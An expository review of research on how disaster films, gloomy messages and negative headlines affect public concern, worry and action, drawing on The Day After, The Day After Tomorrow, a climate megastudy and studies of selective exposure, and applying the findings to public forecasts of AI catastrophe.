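Social scientists surveyed mass audiences before and after they saw two disaster films, *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), about climate change. No researcher appears to have done the same for a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. Climate psychologists have also compared the effects of gloomy messages and other kinds on tens of thousands of people, many more than took part in any of the AI experiments above.

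### The Day After

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on ABC television on 20 November 1983. The film follows families in and around Kansas City as a crisis in Germany turns into nuclear war. Missiles destroy the city, and radiation sickness and violence kill many who survive the blasts. ABC called the film apolitical, and none of its characters argues for or against nuclear weapons. But *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the broadcast, quotes the director, Nicholas Meyer, as wanting to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

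Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected the film to win them supporters. Conservatives feared it would cause hysteria and turn the public against President Reagan's arms policy. Neither prediction came true on a large scale.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and pictured an aftermath with less food, less medical care and fewer survivors. Some also worried more. One of these studies, by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found that attention and worry increased most among less-educated viewers. But the studies repeatedly found no change in views on arms control or defence spending, and the extra attention faded within several weeks.

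One of those policy views had limited room to change, because about 77% of Americans already supported a freeze that included the Soviet Union. The film also didn't recommend a policy. A viewer could finish it horrified by nuclear war and still believe that more missiles were the best way to prevent it. Overpeck describes two families who discussed the film on a television news programme. Both thought it argued against relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The family that supported disarmament welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people, and the family that opposed disarmament called it propaganda.

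Reagan reacted in a similar way, writing in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed". He came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war. He responded by speeding up research on missile defense, which he already favored, and he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. The film seems to have made preventing nuclear war more urgent for him without changing his views on how to do it.

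*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes national telephone surveys conducted just before and just after the broadcast on the same evening. The surveys found no shift in views on weapons or nuclear war, but support for Reagan rose. The paper calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency to support a leader when the country seems to be in danger. The administration's quick response may also have raised his support. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC to say that American policy aimed to prevent such a war, so some people may have heard him before they answered the survey.

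The film also did not cause the wave of distress that many professionals expected. Some psychiatrists had advised people not to watch it alone, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, kept the next day free for upset viewers. Telephone hotlines received few calls. Viewers did describe the film as frightening and depressing, and one study found that the emotional effect lasted at least two weeks, but few seem to have needed help. This is mildly reassuring about scenarios such as *AI 2027*, although people can be distressed without calling a hotline.

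### Publicity before the broadcast

A different picture emerges from a survey that began earlier. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed members of households two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. They agree with Fiske that people thought more about nuclear war and became more pessimistic about surviving it, but the two accounts differ on other outcomes:

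| Outcome | Fiske's review | Schofield and Pavelchak |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of nuclear war | No effect | Changed |
| Belief that one's own political action can help prevent war | No effect | Fell |
| Desire to survive a nuclear war | Fell | Fell |
| Intention to take antinuclear action | Rose, mostly to seek information | Rose, especially among viewers |

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. Schofield and Pavelchak found many changes across the whole sample, including among people who hadn't watched the film. If viewers and non-viewers change equally, a researcher who compares the two groups after the broadcast will conclude that the film had no effect.

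People who didn't watch the film that Sunday probably still heard a good deal about nuclear war that month because of the publicity. Antinuclear groups had been preparing since late summer and were passing around advance copies. *Newsweek* put the film on its cover, ABC helped produce a viewing guide with exercises, and commentators argued for weeks about whether the film would traumatise the country. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility alone appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

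The measured effect of the film can depend on the study's design. Suppose, as an invented example, that average worry on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.0 in early October, 5.4 two weeks before the broadcast and 5.9 just before it, then 6.1 among viewers and 6.0 among non-viewers afterwards. Researchers who telephoned people just before and just after the film would find a rise of 0.2 among viewers. If they had started two weeks before the broadcast, as Schofield and Pavelchak did, they would find a rise of 0.7. If they only compared viewers with non-viewers afterwards, they would find a difference of 0.1. None of these designs would measure the rise of 0.4 between early October and two weeks before the broadcast.

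Publicity may also have changed how people experienced the film. Fiske cites an experiment suggesting that viewers found it more upsetting because they expected to be upset.

However, a survey that covers several weeks can also reflect other events in that period. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November, three days after the broadcast. That could have made people feel less able to prevent a war, whether or not they had watched or heard of the film. Schofield and Pavelchak had no group that missed both the publicity and the news, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

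Comparisons between viewers and non-viewers can also mislead, because the two groups may have differed before the film was shown. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis that found no effect from watching the film, reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards might have concluded that the film made viewers feel more control over political events.

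The effects on behaviour were small. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. Six months later, the *New York Times* reported that one high school student planned to vote partly because of the film, while another said he and his friends had thought it was a flop and soon stopped talking about it.

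### The Day After Tomorrow

Twenty-one years later, *The Day After Tomorrow* gave researchers a similar opportunity. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. A giant wave floods Manhattan, and within days much of the northern hemisphere enters an ice age. Scientists take seriously the possibility that the current could weaken, but the changes in the film are unrealistically fast.

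The geographer Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, three weeks after it opened, and again four months later. He added extra viewers of the film to the second survey so that he could compare them with non-viewers. His article, also named *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers were concerned about global warming. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could stop the Gulf Stream or start an ice age, and more willing to support climate policies and change their own habits. The article gives no figures from the third survey, so it doesn't show how long these differences lasted.

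The gap of 11 percentage points is an upper estimate of the film's effect on concern if concerned people were more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but that may not have removed all of this selection effect. Selection may be less of a problem for a disaster film than for a documentary. In a British survey of people who went to see the film, 74% said they liked the trailer and only 5% said they were interested in films about the climate or the environment.

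A forecast might have a large effect on the people who encounter it but barely change national polls. About a tenth of Americans saw the film in cinemas. If it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised national concern by about 1.1 points, which is well within the usual margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people.

Concern is also a weak measure of how much an issue matters to someone. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz's original article, found that both viewers and non-viewers were more likely to say they were concerned about global warming than to say they worried about it. He thinks this helps explain why Americans called the issue serious but ranked it low among national problems.

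The British survey has the advantage of comparing people with themselves. For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) approached people in a Norwich cinema foyer in June 2004 and asked them to fill in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it. Of the 404 people who began, 301 completed both.

Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Around 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. But the average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 8.

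The film's exaggeration is a plausible reason. In a focus group a month later, one man asked how anyone could "freeze the world in a day", and others said they couldn't tell which parts were science and which were Hollywood. The experiments on imagining an outcome suggest that vivid stories usually make events seem more likely, but that may depend on whether people believe the story could happen. Someone who associates climate change with an instant ice age may become more doubtful about climate change in general, even though it is already happening more slowly.

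This result seems to contradict Leiserowitz's finding that American viewers were more likely to believe the film's premise, but the two studies asked different questions. A viewer can learn that warming could disrupt an ocean current and still doubt that she will live to see it. Leiserowitz also compared viewers with people who hadn't seen the film, so some of his viewers may already have known about the current.

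Some of the rise in concern in Norwich may have had little to do with climate change. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, poverty, AIDS and genetically modified food did not change significantly. The film may have made viewers think about environmental damage in general. Viewers may also have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about the environment, even though Lowe and colleagues hid their connection to a climate research centre.

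Immediately after the film, nearly 44% of participants said they would do more for the climate. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held focus groups with 11 participants, who said their sense of urgency had faded as they returned to everyday life. One had begun to recycle more. Eleven volunteers are not enough to establish how quickly the effect faded in the whole audience. But people willing to spend an evening discussing the film were probably among the most interested in it, so the others may have lost interest even sooner.

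The film also prompted people to look for information, even before it opened. In a separate study, Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their pages on the day of the release and missed much of the early interest. As with *The Day After*, a survey taken a week before the film opened may have come too late to measure views unaffected by the publicity.

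### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

The effects of films are hard to study because researchers can't usually decide who watches them. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues assigned messages at random instead. Their megastudy, an experiment that tests many treatments at once, covered 59,440 people in 63 countries in 2022 and 2023. Each participant received one of 11 messages or exercises that other researchers had proposed, or a literary passage as a control. With about 5,000 people in each group, the study could detect much smaller effects than most of the experiments on AI could.

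One message described the consequences of climate change in what critics call a "doom and gloom" style. Another made the consequences seem closer to the reader's life. In a third exercise, participants wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, explaining what they were doing about the climate now. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions.

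Finally, they could do some dull work to plant real trees. They looked through lists of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and for each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for one tree. The gloomy message had very different effects on the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Most effective message | Its effect | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
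| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it seem closer | +2.3 points | None |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Letter to a child | +2.6 points | None on average |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Gloomy message | +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Pages completed to plant trees (0–8) | None did better than the control text | None | Fewer pages |

The finding of no effect on average belief and policy support comes from a Scientific American article by members of the team. They say their results partly support both sides of a dispute among climate writers. In their view, David Wallace-Wells, a journalist known for frightening accounts of global warming, was right that such messages spread, while the climate scientist Michael Mann and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie were right that these messages can discourage people from acting.

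The evidence that gloomy messages discourage action is weaker than it looks. The letter to a child and the message that made climate change seem closer also reduced tree planting, although the letter raised policy support the most and the other message raised belief the most. All the messages that reduced planting were among those that took the longest to complete, so people may have had less patience left for the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five messages increased planting, but the gloomy one did not, and some messages still reduced it. The analysis was exploratory, so it can't establish how much of the gloomy message's effect was due to impatience.

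The task also left little room for improvement. About 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum, so a message could lower the average much more easily than raise it.

Planting a few trees may also have seemed pointless to people who had just read about climate collapse. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this explanation, but they didn't ask participants whether they felt that way.

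The effects also varied with what people probably believed beforehand. The gloomy message made sceptics more willing to share the climate fact, but it lowered policy support among people whose belief was low to moderate (up to about 65 out of 100). Vlasceanu and colleagues had not asked about these beliefs before the messages, so they estimated them with a statistical model, which makes this finding less certain than the averages for the whole sample.

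Campaigners should be cautious about trusting their instincts on such messages. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how well each message would work in the United States. The scientists predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group's predictions about tree planting were more accurate than assuming no effect.

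### Whether gloom or hope backfires

The idea that frightening messages make people deny a danger owes much to Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011). In *Apocalypse Soon?*, they argued that dire warnings about global warming conflict with the belief that the world is fair. If people get what they deserve, it is hard to accept that children will suffer from a disaster they did nothing to cause. Someone who strongly believes the world is fair can remove the conflict by deciding that the disaster won't happen.

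In their first experiment, 97 students read an article on global warming with either a bleak or a hopeful ending. Among students who believed strongly in a fair world, the bleak ending increased scepticism. A second experiment found a similar pattern among 45 adults who were first prompted to think of the world as fair or unfair.

With 97 people in two groups, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about half a standard deviation. Testing whether the effect depends on another belief takes many more people. Published results from such small samples are often exaggerated or wrong.

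The megastudy, which Willer co-authored, had about 100 times as many people in each group as Feinberg and Willer's first experiment. Its gloomy message did not lower average belief in climate change. This is good evidence against a general tendency for gloom to cause denial, but it isn't a direct replication. Gloom might still increase denial among people who strongly believe the world is fair and reduce it among others. Policy support fell among less convinced participants, which is a reason to keep looking for such differences.

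*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, 2016) compared people who read about progress in limiting carbon emissions with people who read a bleaker message. Those who read about progress felt less at risk and less distressed, but they were also less motivated to reduce emissions. Motivation was much more closely related to distress than to hope.

These results are easier to reconcile if hope about the outcome is kept separate from hope about what action can achieve. Suppose a reader is deciding whether to join a campaign. Her reason to join depends on the size of the risk and on the share of it that she thinks the campaign could remove:

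benefit of the campaign = risk × share of the risk it would remove

The figures below are invented, but they show how both gloom and hope could weaken that reason:

| What she has read | Risk | Share the campaign would remove | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 1.0 point |
| The danger is worse than people think | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| The world is already making progress | 5% | 15% | 0.75 points |
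| Campaigns like this have worked before | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |

The gloomy text doubles her estimate of the risk but convinces her that the campaign can't do much. The report of progress makes the campaign seem more effective but the danger smaller. Only the last text gives her more reason to join, because it doesn't suggest that the problem is going away on its own. Most people don't calculate this way, and they may join for other reasons, such as friendship or anger. But the distinction helps explain why a hopeful message about regulation worked well in Roniger's experiment on AI, while Hornsey and Fielding's good news about emissions reduced people's motivation.

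### Fear appeals and the need for something to do

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to do something about it. Most research on fear appeals concerns health, and a typical message warns smokers about lung cancer and tells them how to quit. Many psychologists have argued that the advice on quitting is essential. Smokers who are frightened but can't see how to quit may try to reduce their fear rather than the danger, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the doctors are exaggerating.

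Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work. Appeals for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, worked better than those for repeated actions, such as exercising.

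In the meta-analysis, fear appeals had a positive effect on average even without a reassuring statement about the action, though an effective action seems to strengthen them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which such messages made things worse, so the meta-analysis does not support the stronger claim that fear backfires when people have nothing to do.

That conclusion may not extend to dangers such as nuclear war. A smoker who reads a leaflet knows that she can protect herself by quitting, even if the leaflet doesn't explain how. A person has no comparable way to protect herself from human extinction. She can write to her representative, but the result depends on thousands of other people and on governments and companies in several countries. She may never learn whether her letter made a difference, whereas a smoker who quits can usually breathe more easily within months.

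In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers of *The Day After* would be less willing to work against nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak found instead that people were more likely to say they intended to take antinuclear action after the broadcast, even though they felt less able to influence events. Fear may have outweighed their doubts for a while. They may also have been more willing to promise action to an interviewer than to take it.

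Offering an action doesn't always solve the problem either. Participants in the climate megastudy could plant trees a few minutes after reading the gloomy message, but they completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. Unless impatience alone explains this, they needed an action that seemed large enough to matter. Campaigners against extinction risks face a difficult choice, because most people can take only small actions, and the ones that might be enough, such as an international treaty, are beyond any individual's control.

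### Fatalism

Fatalists accept that a disaster may happen but believe nothing can prevent it. Fiske describes a survey that divided people by their attitude to nuclear war. One group, the "altruistic fatalists", thought war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and that they should do good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. Another group, the "hedonists", thought war was probable and that this justified enjoying life now. They were only moderately anxious.

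Someone may therefore worry little because she thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or because she has decided that worrying about it is useless. A survey that asks only how likely people think the catastrophe is and how much they worry doesn't show how many of them are fatalists. Researchers would also have to ask whether people think anyone can prevent the catastrophe.

After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, only 4% of viewers surveyed in Norwich said they would do nothing about climate change because there was no point, while 15% said they would like to act but didn't know enough about how. Practical advice might help the second group more than reassurance or more fear would. But recycling and driving less are familiar ways to help the climate, so the share who see no point in acting could be much higher for nuclear war or AI.

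Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens working together could help prevent it. Their family and friends also tended to support their activism. These are correlations, and success as an activist could increase confidence as well as result from it. Still, a film or forecast can easily make people think about a danger for a few weeks, while confidence and supportive friends probably take longer to acquire.

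### How far the comparison with AI holds

People interpreted *The Day After* through the policies they already favored, and this seems to be the pattern most likely to recur with AI. Reagan saw nuclear war as a reason for missile defence, and others saw it as a reason for a freeze. A reader who accepts that advanced AI could kill everyone might want governments to halt its development. Another might want her own country to build it first, because she thinks a rival would be less careful. If both became more worried after reading the same forecast, their opposite reactions could leave average support for a pause unchanged.

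Publicity will probably have similar effects for AI forecasts. If newspapers discuss a forecast for weeks, people who never read it will still learn its main claim. Comparing readers with non-readers will then understate the combined effect of the forecast and its coverage. A before-and-after survey will also be difficult, because AI is in the news so often that researchers will rarely find a quiet month for the first measurement.

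But nuclear war was a familiar danger in 1983. People already knew about Hiroshima, and those surveyed in Pittsburgh around that time put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. The film could make the aftermath more vivid, but most viewers already knew that nuclear weapons might kill them. Many people have never considered how AI could cause extinction, so a forecast may change their risk estimates more than the film changed estimates of nuclear war. The newcomers at the Harvard talk reacted this way, though that event had no control group.

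Readers also have more reason to doubt an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, whereas no AI has come close to wiping out humanity. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, the people in Norwich were more concerned but thought the danger less likely, apparently because the film went too far. A scenario in which AI takes over within a few months could have the same effect on someone who might have accepted a slower one.

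Belief in climate change already averaged about 86 out of 100 in the megastudy, and gloomy messages reduced policy support only among people well below that level. Far fewer people are as sure that AI threatens humanity, so a larger share of the public might react badly to a gloomy message about it. However, the two beliefs weren't measured on equivalent scales, and people can be unsure about AI because the subject is new to them, without feeling the political hostility that many climate sceptics feel.

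Climate change is also a poor model for what people can do about AI. Individuals can reduce their own emissions, if only slightly, but giving up chatbots does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Nuclear war is a closer comparison because governments controlled the weapons and citizens could act only through politics. The antinuclear movement had a simple demand and local groups in many towns, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York the year before *The Day After* aired. Viewers who wanted to act could join the movement immediately, but few appear to have done more than ask for information.

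## Who chooses to read about doom

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose what participants read. Elsewhere people mostly choose for themselves, as the audience at the Harvard talk did, and this selection effect can be large.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% and 900 put it at 5%. Over a month, 60% of the worried group and 10% of the others read articles that predict doom, and nobody changes their estimate.

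| | People at 40% | People at 5% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about doom | 60 | 90 | 19% |
| Did not | 40 | 810 | 6.6% |

A researcher who surveyed these people at the end of the month would find that readers' average estimate was almost three times as high as non-readers', and she might conclude that the articles had frightened people. But readers would still average 16% even if the articles had lowered every reader's estimate by three points.

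The median is 5% in both groups because worried people, although six times as likely to read about doom, are so few that they make up only 40% of the readers. A researcher who reported medians would therefore find no gap. The gap in averages would also disappear if she compared people who started with the same estimate, but she would need to have asked for their estimates before they read anything.

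### Negative words and clicks

The best evidence on whether gloom attracts readers comes from clicks, because people may not know or admit what they like to read. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed headline tests from Upworthy, an American website that at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one of them at random. The analysis covered 12,448 tests with more than one headline, run from January 2013 to April 2015. Visitors saw the headlines 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

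For one story about immigration, 0.65% of visitors clicked on a headline that called some people's attitudes "ridiculous", and 0.41% clicked on one whose writer had "laughed". Those headlines differed in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Robertson and colleagues used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in all the headlines, then estimated how the counts affected clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

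These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared.

About 22% of the tests in the archive may not have been properly randomised. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, thinks that for several months a caching fault made the site show everyone one headline for a while, then the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed the same archive differently. They also found that negative words helped, but found no significant effect of positive words.

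The results have limited relevance to extinction. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with sadness, fear and anger would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words slightly reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. A headline about AI killing everyone is more frightening than sad. Gligorić and colleagues also point out that most of the stories concerned everyday life and entertainment.

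Each test compared headlines for a single story, so the data can't show whether people would choose a story about extinction over one about a new medical test. The archive also has no information about individual visitors, so an extra click on a gloomy headline could have come from someone who was already worried or from someone who had never thought about the subject.

### How small advantages add up

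An editor would not notice the effect of one negative word in a single test. Each test in Robertson and colleagues' pilot sample had about 16,670 participants, so with four headlines, each would get roughly 58 clicks. One more negative word would add between one and two clicks, while chance alone would typically move a headline's total by seven or eight.

Selection can still favor gloomy headlines over thousands of tests. The estimates by Gligorić and colleagues imply that between two otherwise similar headlines, the one with a negative word would win about 54% of the time. An editor who always wrote one gloomy and one neutral version and published the winner would publish slightly more gloomy headlines than neutral ones, even if she had no preference.

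Algorithms can magnify the advantage by acting on it repeatedly. Suppose a social media site starts by showing gloomy and neutral headlines equally often, then sets each day's mix in proportion to the clicks each kind got the day before. With a 2.3% advantage, the ratio of gloomy to neutral headlines after *n* days is 1.023ⁿ. Gloomy headlines would be about twice as common after 30 days and nearly ten times as common after 100.

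Real sites are more complicated than this. Readers get tired of a style, and Upworthy's click rates fell as its headlines became familiar. Facebook later changed its algorithm to limit clickbait. The headlines Upworthy tested contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so two years of testing had not eliminated positive language.

Sharing may give negative news a further advantage. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* argues that if people share negative articles more, journalists have an incentive to write them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger matter more for sharing than for clicking, because other people can see what someone shares but not what she reads.

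Gloomy headlines also reach people who don't choose to read the articles. More than 98% of the views in the Upworthy tests did not lead to a click. Hoes and Gilardi showed that reading five headlines and their opening lines can make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, so headlines may still influence people who avoid articles about extinction.

### Why people look, and why they look away

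Psychologists have several explanations for why people choose or avoid dark material, and these lead to different predictions about who reads an article on extinction.

In studies of selective exposure, people prefer material that agrees with them. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 300 groups of participants; 84% of the groups were university students. In a typical study, people stated a view and then chose from a list of articles, half of which supported it. On average, they preferred supporting material by 0.36 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. Dolores Albarracín said in a University of Illinois News Bureau article that people sought out opposing views close to a third of the time.

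The preference was about twice as strong on issues tied to people's values (0.51) as on other issues (0.24). It reversed when opposing material was more useful, for instance when participants had to prepare for a debate. The average may also overstate how selective people are in daily life. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* points out that participants who can choose only between supporting and opposing texts can't pick something unrelated, as many real readers do.

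If selective exposure explains who reads about doom, worried people should choose warnings and sceptics should choose articles that dismiss such warnings. If people are drawn more to bad news in general, which psychologists call negativity bias, a warning should attract both groups. The Upworthy data show some negativity bias on average, but they lack information about individuals, so they can't show whether sceptics share it.

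Other psychologists emphasise morbid curiosity, which Scrivner (2021) defines in *The psychology of morbid curiosity* as a motivation to seek information about dangerous things. People can be morbidly curious without believing they are in danger, just as someone can enjoy programmes about serial killers without expecting to meet one.

Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, tested whether people act on this curiosity. Students in Amsterdam saw two small pictures for two seconds, then chose which to view at full size. Across a pilot and three further studies, this is how often they chose the negative picture:

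| Negative picture | Over a neutral picture | Over a positive picture |
|---|---|---|
| People in a violent or deadly scene | 58–70% | 43–47% |
| Close-up of an injury or dead body | 35–53% | 32–35% |
| Dangerous animal or insects | 35–47% | 30% |

The students were curious about other people in trouble but much less drawn to gore. They slightly preferred pleasant pictures to violent scenes, and chose pleasant pictures about twice as often as close-ups of an injury or dead body. An article on extinction might attract more readers than a dull article about software, but fewer than a cheerful article. An information sheet warned students that the pictures could be shocking, so the most squeamish may not have signed up.

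Scrivner developed a questionnaire to measure morbid curiosity and gave it to 137 people before a similar task. Their scores explained about half of the variation in how often they chose morbid material. Answering the questionnaire first may account for some of this link, since people who had just called themselves curious about violence might have wanted to act consistently. In another of his studies, people's scores were stable over four to six weeks, which suggests part of the difference between readers and non-readers is a lasting difference in personality.

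In *Curious about threats* (2023), Scrivner and Stubbersfield found that people who chose more morbid material were also more likely to read a conspiracy theory about an event instead of the mainstream explanation. Curiosity about the minds of dangerous people was the best predictor of this choice. Stories in which an AI secretly plots against its makers might appeal to the same readers, but the study didn't include such stories.

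Some psychologists think people look at a possible danger to find out whether they need to avoid it, which is often called threat monitoring. *The threat sensitivity scale* describes a measure of morbid curiosity based on this idea. The idea overlaps with Scrivner's account, since he also thinks curiosity about danger helps people learn to stay safe. But someone who is only monitoring a threat should lose interest once she knows how serious it is and what to do. She should also want reliable information even if it contradicts her beliefs, which fits the finding by Hart and colleagues that people sometimes choose useful information over information they agree with.

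*Information Avoidance* (2017), by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, reviews evidence that people turn down free and useful information because they expect it to upset them. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, choose not to take the genetic test. By this reasoning, the most frightened people may be the least likely to read about extinction, especially if they think they can't do anything about it.

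An experiment on health information supports a milder version of this idea. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* tentatively reports that people told of a threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. Hart and colleagues collected some older results that fit this pattern. In a 1972 study, smokers who were very concerned about their health strongly preferred material that supported smoking (0.89 standard deviations), while less concerned smokers had no such preference.

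### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts differ most clearly on who would open an article headed, say, "Experts raise their estimate of AI extinction":

| Explanation | Most likely readers | What would put them off |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for agreement | People who already think AI is dangerous | A headline that the danger is exaggerated |
| Negativity bias | Most people, whatever they believe | A more positive headline |
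| Morbid curiosity | People who like reading about danger, including many sceptics | A dry or technical treatment |
| Threat monitoring | People who think the danger may affect them | Learning nothing new |
| Avoidance | People who are not very frightened | Having nothing they can do |

Researchers could test these predictions by asking people how risky they think AI is and how much it worries them, then a week later letting them choose between a warning about AI, a reassuring article about it and an article about something else. If frightened people mostly chose the warning, that would suggest they were seeking agreement or monitoring the threat rather than avoiding the subject. To tell the first two motives apart, the researchers could tell half the participants that the reassuring article contained important new evidence. People who were monitoring the threat should then switch to that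 article, while those who wanted agreement should still choose the warning.

More than one explanation is probably right. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, a brain-imaging study, treats the decision to look as a balance between what a person expects to learn and how unpleasant they expect it to be. The same person could follow AI news closely in a calm month and avoid it after losing their job. A survey in either month would misrepresent how they usually behave.

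### Doomscrolling and anxiety

Doomscrolling means continuing to scroll through bad news online even though it is distressing. Reza Shabahang and colleagues surveyed students in Iran and the United States for a 2024 article and found that those who doomscrolled more also reported more existential anxiety. Existential anxiety is unease about death and the meaning of life, so a person can have it without thinking about existential risk from AI.

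This correlation comes from a single survey, so anxious people may just look for more bad news, or loneliness may cause both.

Experiments provide better evidence that bad news affects mood. In 1997 Wendy Johnston and Graham Davey showed people a 14-minute television news bulletin with mostly negative, neutral or positive stories. Those who watched the negative bulletin became sadder and more anxious, and were more inclined to imagine their own worries ending in disaster. The experiment shows a short-term effect on people who didn't choose their bulletin, but not how long the mood lasted or whether people who choose bad news react the same way.

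People who scroll through alarming news for hours may be unusually sensitive to it and unable to stop, or so hardened that they can bear it. An experiment that assigns everyone the same bulletin averages the effects on both groups. To learn about habitual readers, researchers could ask them to give up such news for a few weeks, with a randomly chosen half starting later as the control group.

### Reinforcing spirals

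Worry may lead people to read about a danger, and the reading may then worry them more. The communication researcher Michael Slater calls this a reinforcing spiral. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* applies his idea to partisan news and notes some evidence both that partisan material makes people's views more extreme and that people with extreme views seek it out.

A spiral doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose each extra percentage point on a woman's risk estimate leads her to read two more articles, and each article raises her estimate by 0.1 points. If a friend persuades her to raise it by five points, she reads ten more articles, which add one point, and that point leads to two more articles, which add 0.2. The total rise is

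5 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.2) = 6.25 points

Reading has added only a quarter to the original change. The spiral would run away only if each point led to enough reading to add at least one more point. Even then it would eventually stop, because probabilities can't exceed 100% and people have limited time to read.

Researchers can test for a spiral with panel data, which come from asking the same people the same questions several times. In the simplest version, they estimate two equations:

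later worry = a + b × earlier worry + c × earlier reading

later reading = d + e × earlier reading + f × earlier worry

If c is positive, people who read more become more worried than others who started equally worried. If f is positive, worried people go on to read more than others who had read the same amount. A spiral requires both c and f to be positive. In the example of 1,000 people, f would be positive but c would be zero.

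Lasting differences between people can still mislead researchers. Someone with a lot of morbid curiosity may read more and worry more in every survey, and because each survey measures her worry imperfectly, her reading can seem to predict a rise in worry that never happened. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with her own average and check whether she worried more than usual after a month of reading more than usual. This removes the effect of stable traits, but not of events such as a layoff, which could make her read more in March and worry more in April.

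The timing of the surveys matters too. If an article worries people for a week and the surveys are three months apart, researchers will probably find no effect of reading. This may be why Battiston and colleagues found no remaining differences after two months.

Rebecca Thompson and colleagues (2019) followed more than 4,000 Americans for three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and found what looks like a cycle of worry and news exposure. People who had followed more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of stress six months later, and those with more symptoms worried more about future violence. When a gunman attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, the people who had worried more followed more coverage of the attack and reported more stress. An anxious temperament could have contributed at each step, but the repeated measurements show that the worry came before the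 exposure to the later coverage.

*Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* tested whether people would accept a smaller lottery prize to avoid reading opposing arguments. Participants said whether Spain should give more support to refugees from North Africa. They could then enter a lottery for €10 by agreeing to read eight arguments against their view, or one for €7 by agreeing to read eight arguments for it. Choosing the smaller prize predicted their later views on diversity, though people whose views were already hardening may have been more likely to refuse the opposing arguments.

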